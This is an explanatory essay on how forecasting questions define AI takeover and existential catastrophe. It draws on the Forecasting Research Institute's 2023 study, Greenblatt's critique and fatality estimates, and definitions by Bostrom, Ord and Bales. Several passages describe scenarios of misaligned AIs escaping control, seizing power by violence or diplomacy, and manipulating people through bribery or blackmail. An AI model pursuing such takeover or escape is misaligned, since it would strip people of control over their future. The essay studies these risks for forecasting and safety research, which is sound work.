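# Defining AI takeover in forecasting questions, and which futures each definition counts as bad

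## What a forecasting question about AI takeover has to settle

AI takeover broadly means AI systems gaining decisive power over what happens in the world at humans' expense. Researchers and forecasting websites regularly ask people how likely this is, or how likely some wider "AI catastrophe" is. The answers vary widely, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because the questions differ in which outcomes they include.

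A 2023 study shows how much the second part can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together one group of people who were worried about AI and another who were much less so. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median member of the worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, while the median in the other group was 0.12%. When the same people considered a wider list of harms (major declines in population, very low well-being, extinction) over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The list and the deadline changed together, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the difference. But quoting either pair of medians as the two groups' view of "AI risk" without the definition would be a mistake.

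### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question asks about the future, and people answer it with a probability or a date. Somebody later settles it by rules written in advance, called resolution criteria, which specify what events make the answer yes and by when. The resolver is the person, panel or source that decides whether events have met the criteria. On GJ Open, for example, members estimate the likelihood of future events and then learn how their accuracy compares with the crowd's, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

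Sometimes most of the machinery fits into a title. On the forecasting platform Metaculus a user, lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, named a cause, a threshold and a deadline in one line. In October 2025 the site showed a 2% chance, from 76 forecasters. (If the answer turns out to be yes, hardly anyone will be left to record it, which is a difficulty with every question about extinction.)

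Words that seem clear when a forecasting question is written can turn out to be ambiguous later. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on restaurants selling cultured meat for under $100. By the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because people could argue about "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant", and an arbiter had to step in. Precise criteria can lead to an official answer that doesn't match what happened. The paper also describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the official answer was no because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

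If "restaurant" can cause a dispute, "power" and "control" certainly can. A question writer who replaces them with something countable should also change the dramatic headline, because Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* state that a question's title and wording should match its resolution conditions. A question titled "AI takeover" whose criteria mention only a death toll would break that rule.

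Studies with many forecasters usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. In a group of 11, that is the sixth answer. One extreme answer has little effect on the median, but the median doesn't show how widely the answers vary. At the end of the 2023 study, the less worried group's forecasts of existential catastrophe ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, with a mean of 0.46%, and the worried group's ranged from 2.4% to 55%, with a mean of 23.8%. The means differ by a factor of about fifty, much less than the medians do, and the less worried group's highest forecast was only 0.4 percentage points below the worried group's lowest.

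### The 2023 study

FRI designed the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, and FRI published the results in March 2024. The 22 participants formed two groups of 11.

The skeptic group came from a 2022 FRI tournament on threats to humanity. They had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for their collaboration and the quality of their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and two were experts in a relevant field. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people they expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely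 among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and tried to summarize each other's views in one-on-one video calls. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast on the larger question. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

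FRI chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between their forecasts doesn't measure how far experts and superforecasters differ in general. Superforecasters also earned their records on a different kind of question. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most of the evidence on such forecasting concerns geopolitical events up to two years ahead, and that nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. The forecasts date from the spring of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, so they are not current estimates. They are more useful for comparing how the same people responded to differently worded questions.

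### Eight example futures

Definitions of takeover tend to agree on the most extreme case and disagree on the others. The futures below are described briefly on purpose, and a careful question writer would want to know more about each one.

- **A.** AI kills everyone.
- **B.** AIs take over by force. Many people survive, and the economy keeps growing.
- **C.** AIs gain legal rights and peacefully acquire most wealth and power.
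- **D.** Humans knowingly hand their decisions to AI advisers, and live well.
- **E.** Humans and AI merge.
- **F.** A few people rule permanently through obedient AI.
- **G.** AI causes a collapse of civilization, from which humanity recovers.
- **H.** Humans stay in charge, but life becomes miserable.

Some of these are closer to what forecasters expect than they may seem. When the FRI researchers examined what the skeptics expected instead of an existential catastrophe, the answers included E (a gradual merging that did not cleanly fit the study's criteria) and G.

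Suppose a forecaster thinks at most one of the eight will happen. She gives A 2%, B 3%, C 10%, D 15%, E 5%, F 4%, G 3% and H 5%, which leaves 53% for everything else. The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any such forecast. Her probability of human extinction is 2%. Her probability that AIs will come to hold decisive power is 15%, the sum of A, B and C, or 30% if D counts too. Her probability of serious harm to humanity from AI is 17%, the sum of A, B, F, G and H. All four figures come from the same beliefs, and an interviewer could fairly report any of them as her "probability of AI doom".

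### Takeover, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes the best-known story behind fears of takeover, in which highly capable AIs seek power, acquire it, and use it to cause either human extinction or the disempowerment of humanity. Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to shape their own future, whether or not they die. A and B fit this story. Bales treats extreme concentration of power, as in F, as a separate worry, along with "systemic disempowerment", which emerges from the actions of many agents and from diffuse changes in the world, with no single culprit or acute event. C could come about in that way without any AI having planned it.

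"Loss of control" is a looser phrase. It usually means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but it could refer to losing control of one program or of all human affairs. One participant in the 2023 study, under the alias Quentin, imagined states misusing AI systems and then losing control of them, possibly leading to human extinction. If a question used the phrase without defining it, forecasters would have to guess whether losing control is enough for a yes, or whether a catastrophe must follow.

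Existential catastrophe has a longer history and more careful definitions. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, however horrible. Bostrom's examples include a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade. G is therefore outside his definition, however many people die in the collapse.

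Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept extinction and reworded the rest as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". By "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species, so our descendants could change beyond recognition without a catastrophe. On this view E may be all right, and a permanent ban on such changes might itself be a catastrophe. He adds that a catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, although he thinks it usually would be. He would still count a particular extinction as a catastrophe even if it were fairly benign on some theories of value.

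In C, the AIs that end up with the world's wealth are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life themselves. If so, C is a catastrophe only if what they go on to build falls drastically short of what could have been. The same is true of A if the definition is read literally. Bostrom plainly didn't intend this in 2002, when he listed a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind among the ways intelligent life might end. But a forecaster who had only the one-sentence definition could reasonably be unsure whether A counts.

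*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) gives a shorter definition, in which existential risks threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". F closely fits the description of a dystopia, provided that the rule is a terrible one. H qualifies only if the misery is irreversible, and whether B qualifies depends on what future is still possible for the survivors. G again falls outside the definition, since Ord explicitly excludes new dark ages.

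Even "no way back" is less clear than it sounds. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the earth, with only a slight chance of escape. It is odd to call this an existential catastrophe if humanity might recover from it, but not calling it one excludes the sort of event that people worried about existential risk want to prevent. They conclude that potential comes in degrees, and propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. This seems to me a philosophical improvement, but it makes it harder for a judge to look up whether the definition has been met.

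FRI ran into the same problem in practice. One of its researchers, Jhrosenberg, explained in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the team had at first wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition. Even after interviewing experts, they struggled to find satisfying criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia, and especially for the destruction of long-term potential. The definition they settled on covers only extinction and unrecoverable collapse, so the 20% and the 0.12% exclude F and most versions of B.

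### The six choices

Anyone who writes a question about AI takeover makes six choices, sometimes without noticing.

The harm threshold sets how bad things have to get. It can be a number of deaths, a fall in economic output or a score on a survey of well-being. These have the advantage of being measurable, but a question that uses one may miss a takeover that does little measurable damage. For example, a threshold based on deaths would miss both C and D.

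A question writer who cares about control can use a test of power, with or without a harm threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this in its displacement question, where participants gave the year, if any, by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force deciding the future. B and C would both count as displacement. D is hard to classify because it is unclear whether people who always follow advice are still deciding anything. Some participants said they did not necessarily regard displacement as bad, and FRI warned that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad.

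Consent and cause both concern how the world arrived at the outcome. In an exchange with Jhrosenberg, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested requiring that the AIs in control either were never meant to be humanity's successors, or were meant to be but turned out importantly misaligned (that is, with goals their makers did not intend). Under the FRI study's consent clause, a world where all humans choose to become digital entities would not be an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe met the study's test for cause if it would not have occurred without developments in AI after 2022. That test does not distinguish misuse, where people turn AI to bad ends, from misalignment. An extinction that terrorists brought about with an AI-designed virus would meet it, just as A does.

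The deadline, which limits when the bad outcome must begin, is easy to confuse with the permanence condition, which sets how long it must last. In the FRI study, a collapse had to begin before 2100 and then continue for at least a million years. The deadline matters most for people who expect AI to transform the world slowly, because they can consistently give a low probability for this century and a high one for the millennium. Permanence separates G from an unrecoverable collapse, and someone living through the aftermath in 2100 could not be sure which of the two they were in.

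A forecasting question also has to settle which outcomes it covers. It may concern one event or a cluster, and adding an event to the cluster can never lower the probability that at least one of them happens. Long lists include futures that a narrower question misses, such as H, but they make the total harder to interpret, because two people who both say 30% may fear entirely different things. Short lists are easier to interpret but can miss bad futures. Bales argues that disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms from AI could interact until together they amount to a catastrophe, even if no AI ever takes over. A question about takeover alone would resolve as "no" in that case.

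Finally, a question has to settle who decides the answer. A government statement may be enough to confirm a missile launch, but takeover has no such source, so question writers rely on people's judgment. Many of the entries in *Long list of AI questions* use a "resolution council", a body that would make a subjective judgment where nothing more solid is available. Rosenberg and colleagues left the question of cause to a panel of researchers at the funder, half of them working on global health and half on long-run risks to humanity, and required that more than 80% of them agree that AI was responsible. That threshold makes a yes difficult to get, since the answer would be no even if 70% of the panel blamed AI.

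## Counting deaths and economic collapse

The most common way to make a question about AI catastrophe checkable is to set a threshold for deaths, population or economic output. Anyone with the statistics can then see whether the world has crossed it. A panel may still have to decide whether AI was responsible, but nobody has to define "power" or "control".

The drawback is that a death toll is only a proxy for what people fear. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A death toll is a good proxy for takeover only if AIs that take over kill people, and forecasters disagree about whether they would.

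### Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years

The main question in the 2023 study was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Under the study's definition the answer is yes if humanity goes extinct, or if it goes through an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse has to begin before 2100 and take at least one of two forms:

- world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break;
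- the human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break.

Both limits are extremely low. World output of $1 trillion a year would be $125 for each of 8 billion people. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a skeptic who concluded during the study that output this low would mean the death of at least 85% or so of the population. The economic test is therefore close to being another test of how many people die, and losing half of world output would come nowhere near meeting it. Partly for this reason, the skeptic lowered their forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had earlier raised it from 0.1%, partly because they noticed that the disaster doesn't have to be complete by 2100. If AI did enough damage to the population or the economy this century, and the survivors died out in 2120 or 2220, the answer would still be yes.

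The study also defined who is human. A creature counts if it descends from people alive in 2022 through a chain of live births, if it can mate with them and produce viable offspring, or if at least half of an imagined panel of 100 biology professors would place it in the genus *Homo*. These rules keep gradual biological change from counting as extinction. The clause about people who choose to become digital covers only the case where everyone does so. If nearly everyone made that choice and fewer than a million people stayed biological, the population test would be met on a literal reading, and researchers at the funder would have to rule on the case.

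At the start of the study, the median concerned participant gave this catastrophe a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 0.10%. Two months later, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments had responded, or now seemed likely to respond, more seriously to AI than they had assumed. The most worried person in the study went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without humans dying out immediately, perhaps because the AI needs time to use up the Earth's resources, or because it keeps some people to trade with distant aliens. This participant put 10% on a takeover without extinction, so their fear of takeover itself may hardly have changed.

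### Lower thresholds

As a check, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant said 32% and the median skeptic said 1%. They describe these forecasts as closer than the ones for existential catastrophe. The ratio between the two groups' forecasts does fall, from about 170 to 32, but the gap grows from about 20 to 31 percentage points.

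The skeptics' median rose about eightfold, and the concerned group's by a little over half. If we treat each group's two medians as one person's estimates, which is only roughly right, the concerned person thinks an existential catastrophe is about 60% as likely as a mass killing on this scale, and the skeptic thinks it is about 12% as likely. The skeptics evidently expected such disasters to stop well short of wiping out humanity. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of killing people in remote places and the chance that society would respond successfully. They also note that a large gap between the groups remains at the lower threshold, so the disagreement can't only be about whether a few people would survive. One skeptic called both a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity "too damn high" and thought the gap should make no difference to policy.

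The institute had used two thresholds in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the skeptic group. From June to October of that year, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields forecast threats to humanity. The tournament's extinction question also resolved as yes if AI reduced the population below 5,000. Its catastrophe question asked whether more than 10% of humans would die within a five-year period. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%.

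Many of the superforecasters' arguments applied only to extinction. Forecasters pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in groups with no outside contact, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI would push the population below 5,000, but it is almost irrelevant to whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity in the cities.

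Superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear weapons differently depending on the threshold. At the 10% threshold, they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). But they thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 short-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, so their record so far does not show which group to believe.

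The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. Its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, included a far lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that the event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035.

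On this question the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, whereas in 2022 they were less pessimistic than the experts about extinction and catastrophe. The threshold may not fully explain the reversal, because the people and the year also differed, but a forecaster can give a high answer to this question without believing in takeover. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A single severe failure in a power grid or a hospital network could be enough to meet the threshold.

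In the same wave, forecasters answered a question about an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress, median expert | Rapid progress, median expert |
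|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The threshold is the same in both columns, so the difference between them comes from beliefs about AI. Some forecasters also doubted that any disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because they expected smaller ones to frighten governments into acting first. The 2022 experts' 12% is not directly comparable to the 10% in the rapid scenario, because the 12% was not conditional on rapid progress and the two panels had different members.

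A precise death toll also doesn't settle how to decide whether AI caused the deaths. In the rapid scenario, the median expert forecast was a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. When the researchers calculated AI's share of the total for each expert, the median was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Some experts with high shares argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. If they are right, a question about AI-related deaths will gradually become a question about deaths in general.

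### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who suggested excluding AIs that humans intended as their successors, also estimated that the 2023 definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He saw no particular reason for the economy to collapse or the population to fall below a million. By default, he expects AI to expand the economy massively and whoever holds power to keep some humans around.

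He described five scenarios that he would call existential catastrophes and that fall outside the definition:

- AIs escape human control and take over by violence, killing hundreds of millions or billions of people. Many survive. The AIs keep nearly all resources, but even a billionth of them could support an enormous digital human population. This is B.
- AIs gain control of an AI company, ally with a powerful country and come to control that too. They gather more and more power through trade and diplomacy, and killing people on a large scale is never a good move for them. This lies between B and C.
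- After negotiations, AIs receive various legal rights. They compete peacefully and respect the clearest property rights, though not, for example, humanity's claim to space, and they end up with most power and resources. This is C.
- AIs escape control and want something from the people now alive, perhaps to gloat over them or to make them perform some activity. People survive and suffer things they never agreed to. This has the takeover of B and a misery like that of H, except that humans are no longer in charge.
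- AIs kill nearly everyone and leave fewer than a million people alive. They freeze some and keep the means to recreate a human population, and later give humanity a moderate amount of resources. This starts almost like A and ends a little like G, although the AIs remain in power.

In all five, humans lose control over the future, and AIs that don't represent human interests control most of the universe's resources. Greenblatt accepted that people might not find the scenarios without mass killing so bad, since those now alive could live full lives with reasonable resources. He counted them because of what humanity would lose in the long run, which is close to Ord's reasoning. He added that other AI catastrophes, such as permanent totalitarian rule, would probably also spare the population and the economy, as in F.

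The rules for existential catastrophe do not exclude output from AI outside human control, but the rules for another question in the study do. That question asked whether world output would jump to at least 15% above its previous peak. If a resolver applied the exclusion to existential catastrophe too, B could count as an economic collapse even while AI-run factories multiplied, because the survivors' own output might be below $1 trillion. Greenblatt assumed that the AIs' production would count, which seems the natural reading of the rules as written.

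Jhrosenberg, replying for the institute, called these the kind of details the team wanted for future questions. The study's concerned advisers had thought extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of what mattered, and the forecasts suggested this was true for the concerned participants. The team had also asked about 60% of humanity dying. A large gap remained, and a little extra data suggested that the alternative wouldn't have much changed which cruxes ranked highest.

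This is a fair account of the people in the study. Greenblatt noticed that the concerned group seemed to disagree with him. The most worried participant gave 55% to existential catastrophe and another 10% to takeover without extinction. If all of the 55% involved takeover, the definition covered about 85% of that participant's total takeover probability, compared with 25% of Greenblatt's.

But the check was weaker than it looks, because a question about 60% of humanity dying is also about a death toll and can't show how much peaceful takeover the participants expected. Recruitment may also have favored people who expect mass death, because someone who feared takeover just as much but expected most people to survive would have been less likely to meet FRI's 10% bar for the concerned group.

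### From takeover to extinction

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, Greenblatt later estimated how deadly a takeover would be. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding cases where they acquire it by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. That seems to exclude C, or at least versions where the AIs deal honestly, even though his earlier list of takeover catastrophes included a similar scenario.

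He guesses that, given a takeover, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25%. By extinction he means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He doesn't count it as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman, or if they agree to have their brains scanned and emulated.

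He considers three ways a takeover could kill people. Industrial expansion contributes most to his extinction estimate. AIs with all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill them as a side effect of growth, for example by boiling the oceans. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month. The AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very slight motive to keep people alive might be enough for them to do it.

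He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to spare humans. They might care a little about humans, or some other party, such as aliens they later meet, might reward them for sparing us. He then gives about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another, or never get around to acting on it. This leaves a 68% chance, which he rounds to 70%, that a slight motive exists and is enough. After adjusting for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

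AIs might also want to kill people, which he thinks adds a 4% chance of extinction. They might also kill people to win or keep power. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he guesses that the takeover itself kills about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction. Together these give a roughly 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to around half of all people.

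Other people reach very different numbers from a similar argument. *But why would the AI kill us?* sets out the case that an AI indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with no motive to spare humans would kill them, but disagrees about how likely complete indifference is. One reader who replied to his notes accepted the outline of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. With 15% in place of his 85%, Greenblatt's first multiplication gives a 12% chance, instead of 68%, that a slight motive to spare humans exists and is enough. For someone who believes this, takeover and extinction nearly coincide, and a death threshold tracks both well.

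In 2026, in an online exchange, somebody asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He replied that AI takeover in that period was about 35% likely, and that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimates of what would follow. Multiplying the two gives

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875,

or about 9%, for a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction. The expected share of humanity killed is 0.35 × 0.5, or about 17%.

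The 9% includes extinction up to 300 years after a takeover, because Greenblatt's 25% allows that long. In the same exchange, he said he imagined most deaths coming within a few years, while full extinction could take considerably longer. The probability that a takeover leaves everyone dead by the end of the ten years must therefore be lower than 9%, but his numbers aren't enough to work out how much lower. The calculation also assumes that the two men mean the same thing by takeover.

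A threshold of 10% of humanity would give a different answer, between about 16% and 35% if only takeovers count. If takeovers kill half of humanity in expectation, at least 44% of them must kill more than a tenth of it. That share, p, is smallest when those takeovers kill everyone and the rest kill exactly a tenth. The expected toll is then p + 0.1 × (1 − p), which equals 0.5 when p is 4/9, or about 44%. Multiplying this by the 35% chance of takeover gives the lower bound of about 16%. This ignores the requirement that the deaths fall within five years, which Greenblatt's remark about timing suggests would usually be met.

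So one set of beliefs yields 35% for takeover, between 16% and 35% for the death of a tenth of humanity, and about 9% for extinction. Different beliefs can also yield the same probability. A forecaster who thinks takeover is 10% likely, and is 90% sure that it would kill everyone, also gives 9% for extinction by AI takeover. If a survey asked only about extinction, the two forecasters would appear to agree, although the first thinks takeover is three and a half times as likely as the second does.

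### Which of the eight futures a threshold counts

The table below applies three of the thresholds to futures A to H, assuming that each begins before the deadline and that the resolver blames AI for it.

| Future | Extinction or million-year collapse | Over 10% dead in five years | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B. Violent takeover, many survive | No | Depends on the toll | Almost certainly |
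| C. Peaceful takeover by wealth | No | No | Not from the takeover itself |
| D. Humans defer to AI advisers | No | No | Not from the deference itself |
| E. Humans and AI merge | No, if all choose it | No | Not from the merger itself |
| F. Permanent rule by a few | No | Depends on the rulers | Probably |
| G. Collapse, then recovery | No | Probably | Yes |
| H. Humans in charge, but miserable | No | No | Possibly |

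Only A clearly meets the 2023 definition. The hypothetical forecaster in the previous section gave A a 2% chance, so she would answer 2% to the study's main question, even though she thinks there is a 15% chance that AIs will come to hold decisive power.

With the 10% threshold, her answer would rise to 5% if G is deadly enough, and to as much as 12% if B and F are too. Most of that increase could come from futures where no AI holds power, namely G, where humans recover, and F, where some humans rule. The lowest threshold would bring in part of the 53% she gave to everything else, because a world where little goes wrong could still have one bad accident by 2050. Lowering the threshold can't solve the problem with C, to which she gave 10%, because the AIs in C can take over without anyone dying.

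## Defining takeover as a shift of power to AI

A forecasting question counts a future like C only if it is about who holds power. The displacement question in the 2023 study was an attempt at this. The researchers included it partly because some participants and early readers wanted to discuss "AI takeover", which some people worry about more than mass death or the collapse of civilization.

### What the displacement question commits a respondent to

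Participants named the year by which they expected to agree that AI has displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and that AI has at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023.

No one is assigned to resolve the question, so respondents forecast their own opinion, and anyone who answers 2450 has to imagine what they would think centuries after their death. Two people who lived through the same events, and were both right about what the AIs had done, could still date displacement decades apart.

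"AI" means all AI systems together, whether that is one program or millions with rival aims. "Displaced" covers any way these systems could come to matter more than people, including seizing power, being given it or drifting into it. The definition sets no minimum level of harm.

"Primary" describes rank, so AI can be the primary force while people still make many decisions. "Force" is harder to define, because something can shape the future without choosing anything, as the printing press did. If AI remains a tool that people direct, as some skeptics expected, it could still change the world more than anything else does, and a literal reader might then agree with the first sentence.

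The comparison with other species makes that reading difficult, because a tool doesn't have power over its users. It also makes the definition stricter. If AI decided 60% of what matters and humans the other 40%, AI would be the primary force, but humans would still have far more influence than chimpanzees have now. Someone who treats the second sentence as an extra condition should therefore name a later year than someone who treats it as a paraphrase of the first.

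How much stricter it makes the definition depends on the species. Humans could probably wipe out gorillas, but they could not wipe out bacteria. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that human control over other species has limits. He also doubts that intelligence alone explains this control, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

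The comparison may suggest more than power. The concerned group reasoned partly from history, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. A respondent who has this in mind may picture something like A, while one who thinks of pets or nature reserves may picture B, or even D.

### What a year leaves out

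The median concerned participant answered 2045. The median skeptic answered 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "Never". Rosenberg and colleagues take "Never" to suggest that these three think AI is less than 50% likely to ever displace humans in this way.

By the same logic, a year is when the respondent thinks displacement becomes more likely than not. It gives little information about the chances at any other date. A forecaster who gives displacement a 51% chance by 2045 would answer 2045. Another who gives it 49% by 2045 but doesn't reach 50% until 2450 would answer 2450, although the two disagree by only two percentage points about 2045. A third who gives it 49% by 2045 and almost no chance afterwards would answer "Never".

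The skeptics probably didn't have forecasts like these in mind, because the reasons they gave mostly describe slow change. But the 405-year gap between the medians can't show how much the groups disagree about any particular date. A table in the study divides one group's median by the other's, which makes sense for probabilities but gives 0.83 for the years, as if the groups nearly agreed. Counted from 2023, the concerned median is 22 years away and the skeptic median is 427 years away, about 19 times as far.

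The concerned group's answer also shows how much the question includes besides catastrophe. Someone who held the group's median views would give displacement at least a 50% chance by 2045 but existential catastrophe only a 20% chance by 2100. That person must therefore give at least a 30% chance to futures where AI displaces humans and there is no existential catastrophe, as the study defines it, this century. Some of these futures could still be terrible, like B.

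Others could be good. One skeptic wrote that vastly superintelligent AI will of course take power, and that in most situations they would be upset if it didn't. They expected the AI to have at least somewhat pro-human values, because people would train it on human data and with human goals.

### Why the skeptics expect displacement so late

The two groups gave similar chances that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave 90% and the median concerned participant 88%. The study called this "powerful AI" and would count it as having arrived if more than 60% of a surveyed panel of US economists agreed that it had.

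This is a test of cognitive performance, so a forecaster can consistently expect AI to pass it by 2100 and expect humans to stay in charge for centuries. The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay:

- The remaining domains could include highly important tasks that still need people. The skeptics compared this with self-driving cars, where a "long tail" of difficult cases has held up progress.
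- AI would need physical abilities to gain power over physical resources. They expected these to come later, in line with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find it harder to walk or handle objects than to do things people find intellectually difficult.
- AI might run out of useful training data. Two skeptics expected limited gains from reading text and said they would change their views if AI could learn from sensory data much as humans do.
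- People might not deploy powerful AI widely, because of its cost or because societies decide against it. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, against 4% for the median concerned participant.

The skeptics thought that even if people deploy AI widely, it might remain a tool, like the internet, or act as an agent that human institutions or other AIs keep in check.

The concerned group thought the step from powerful AI to a dangerous superintelligence could be quick, because AI would speed up AI research. They also doubted that AI would have to wait for robots. One of them, Quentin, thought people could carry out physical tasks for an AI, willingly or because of bribery or blackmail, and that an AI could do much else through computer systems.

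One skeptic was most worried about the period before displacement, when AIs would be gaining control over humans but would not yet be clearly superior. The skeptic compared this period to the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war, and raised their forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.4% to 1.1%. A question about when AI finishes displacing humans would miss this risk if war broke out before then and neither side won.

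### Advisers and mergers

Greenblatt asked whether displacement would include people deferring to AI advisers that truly represent their interests, people slowly enhancing themselves until they become artificial intelligences, or humans carefully choosing AIs as their successors. He thought the researchers were trying to find out how powerful AI would be, and that these complications made the answers hard to interpret.

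Jhrosenberg agreed that the question was "highly imperfect". He said that it includes good outcomes in which humans choose to defer to AI advisers, and that its meaning is unclear if AI and humans merge.

The species comparison could exclude some versions of D. Chimpanzees can't dismiss humans, so if people could dismiss their advisers at any time, the advisers would not have the power over them that humans have over chimpanzees. If people could no longer manage without the advisers, it would be less clear whether they had been displaced. The answer would depend on whether people still had a real choice, which a respondent would have to guess about a world decades away.

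E is a problem because the statement compares two groups that would be hard to tell apart after a merger. The study's biological definition of a human, which it used for extinction, would help only a little. It would count a person with AI implants as human, but not a digital copy of the same person. The year of displacement could then depend on which technology people preferred.

Greenblatt suggested asking instead about extremely advanced capabilities and about energy use. Jhrosenberg thought these questions would be useful but wouldn't directly address takeover. AIs in D might use most of the world's energy to do exactly what people want.

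### Three kinds of disempowerment

Part of the difficulty is that "power" has more than one meaning. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that people can have power over others, and can also have the power to do things for themselves. He describes three ways in which AI might disempower humans:

- Domination means that AIs have illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, including finding food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things they find meaningful.
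- Disenfranchisement means that humans lose influence over how civilization develops.

The displacement question is mostly about disenfranchisement. In C, humanity could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, because individuals might still have good homes and friends. In H, people might be incapacitated even though humans still run the world.

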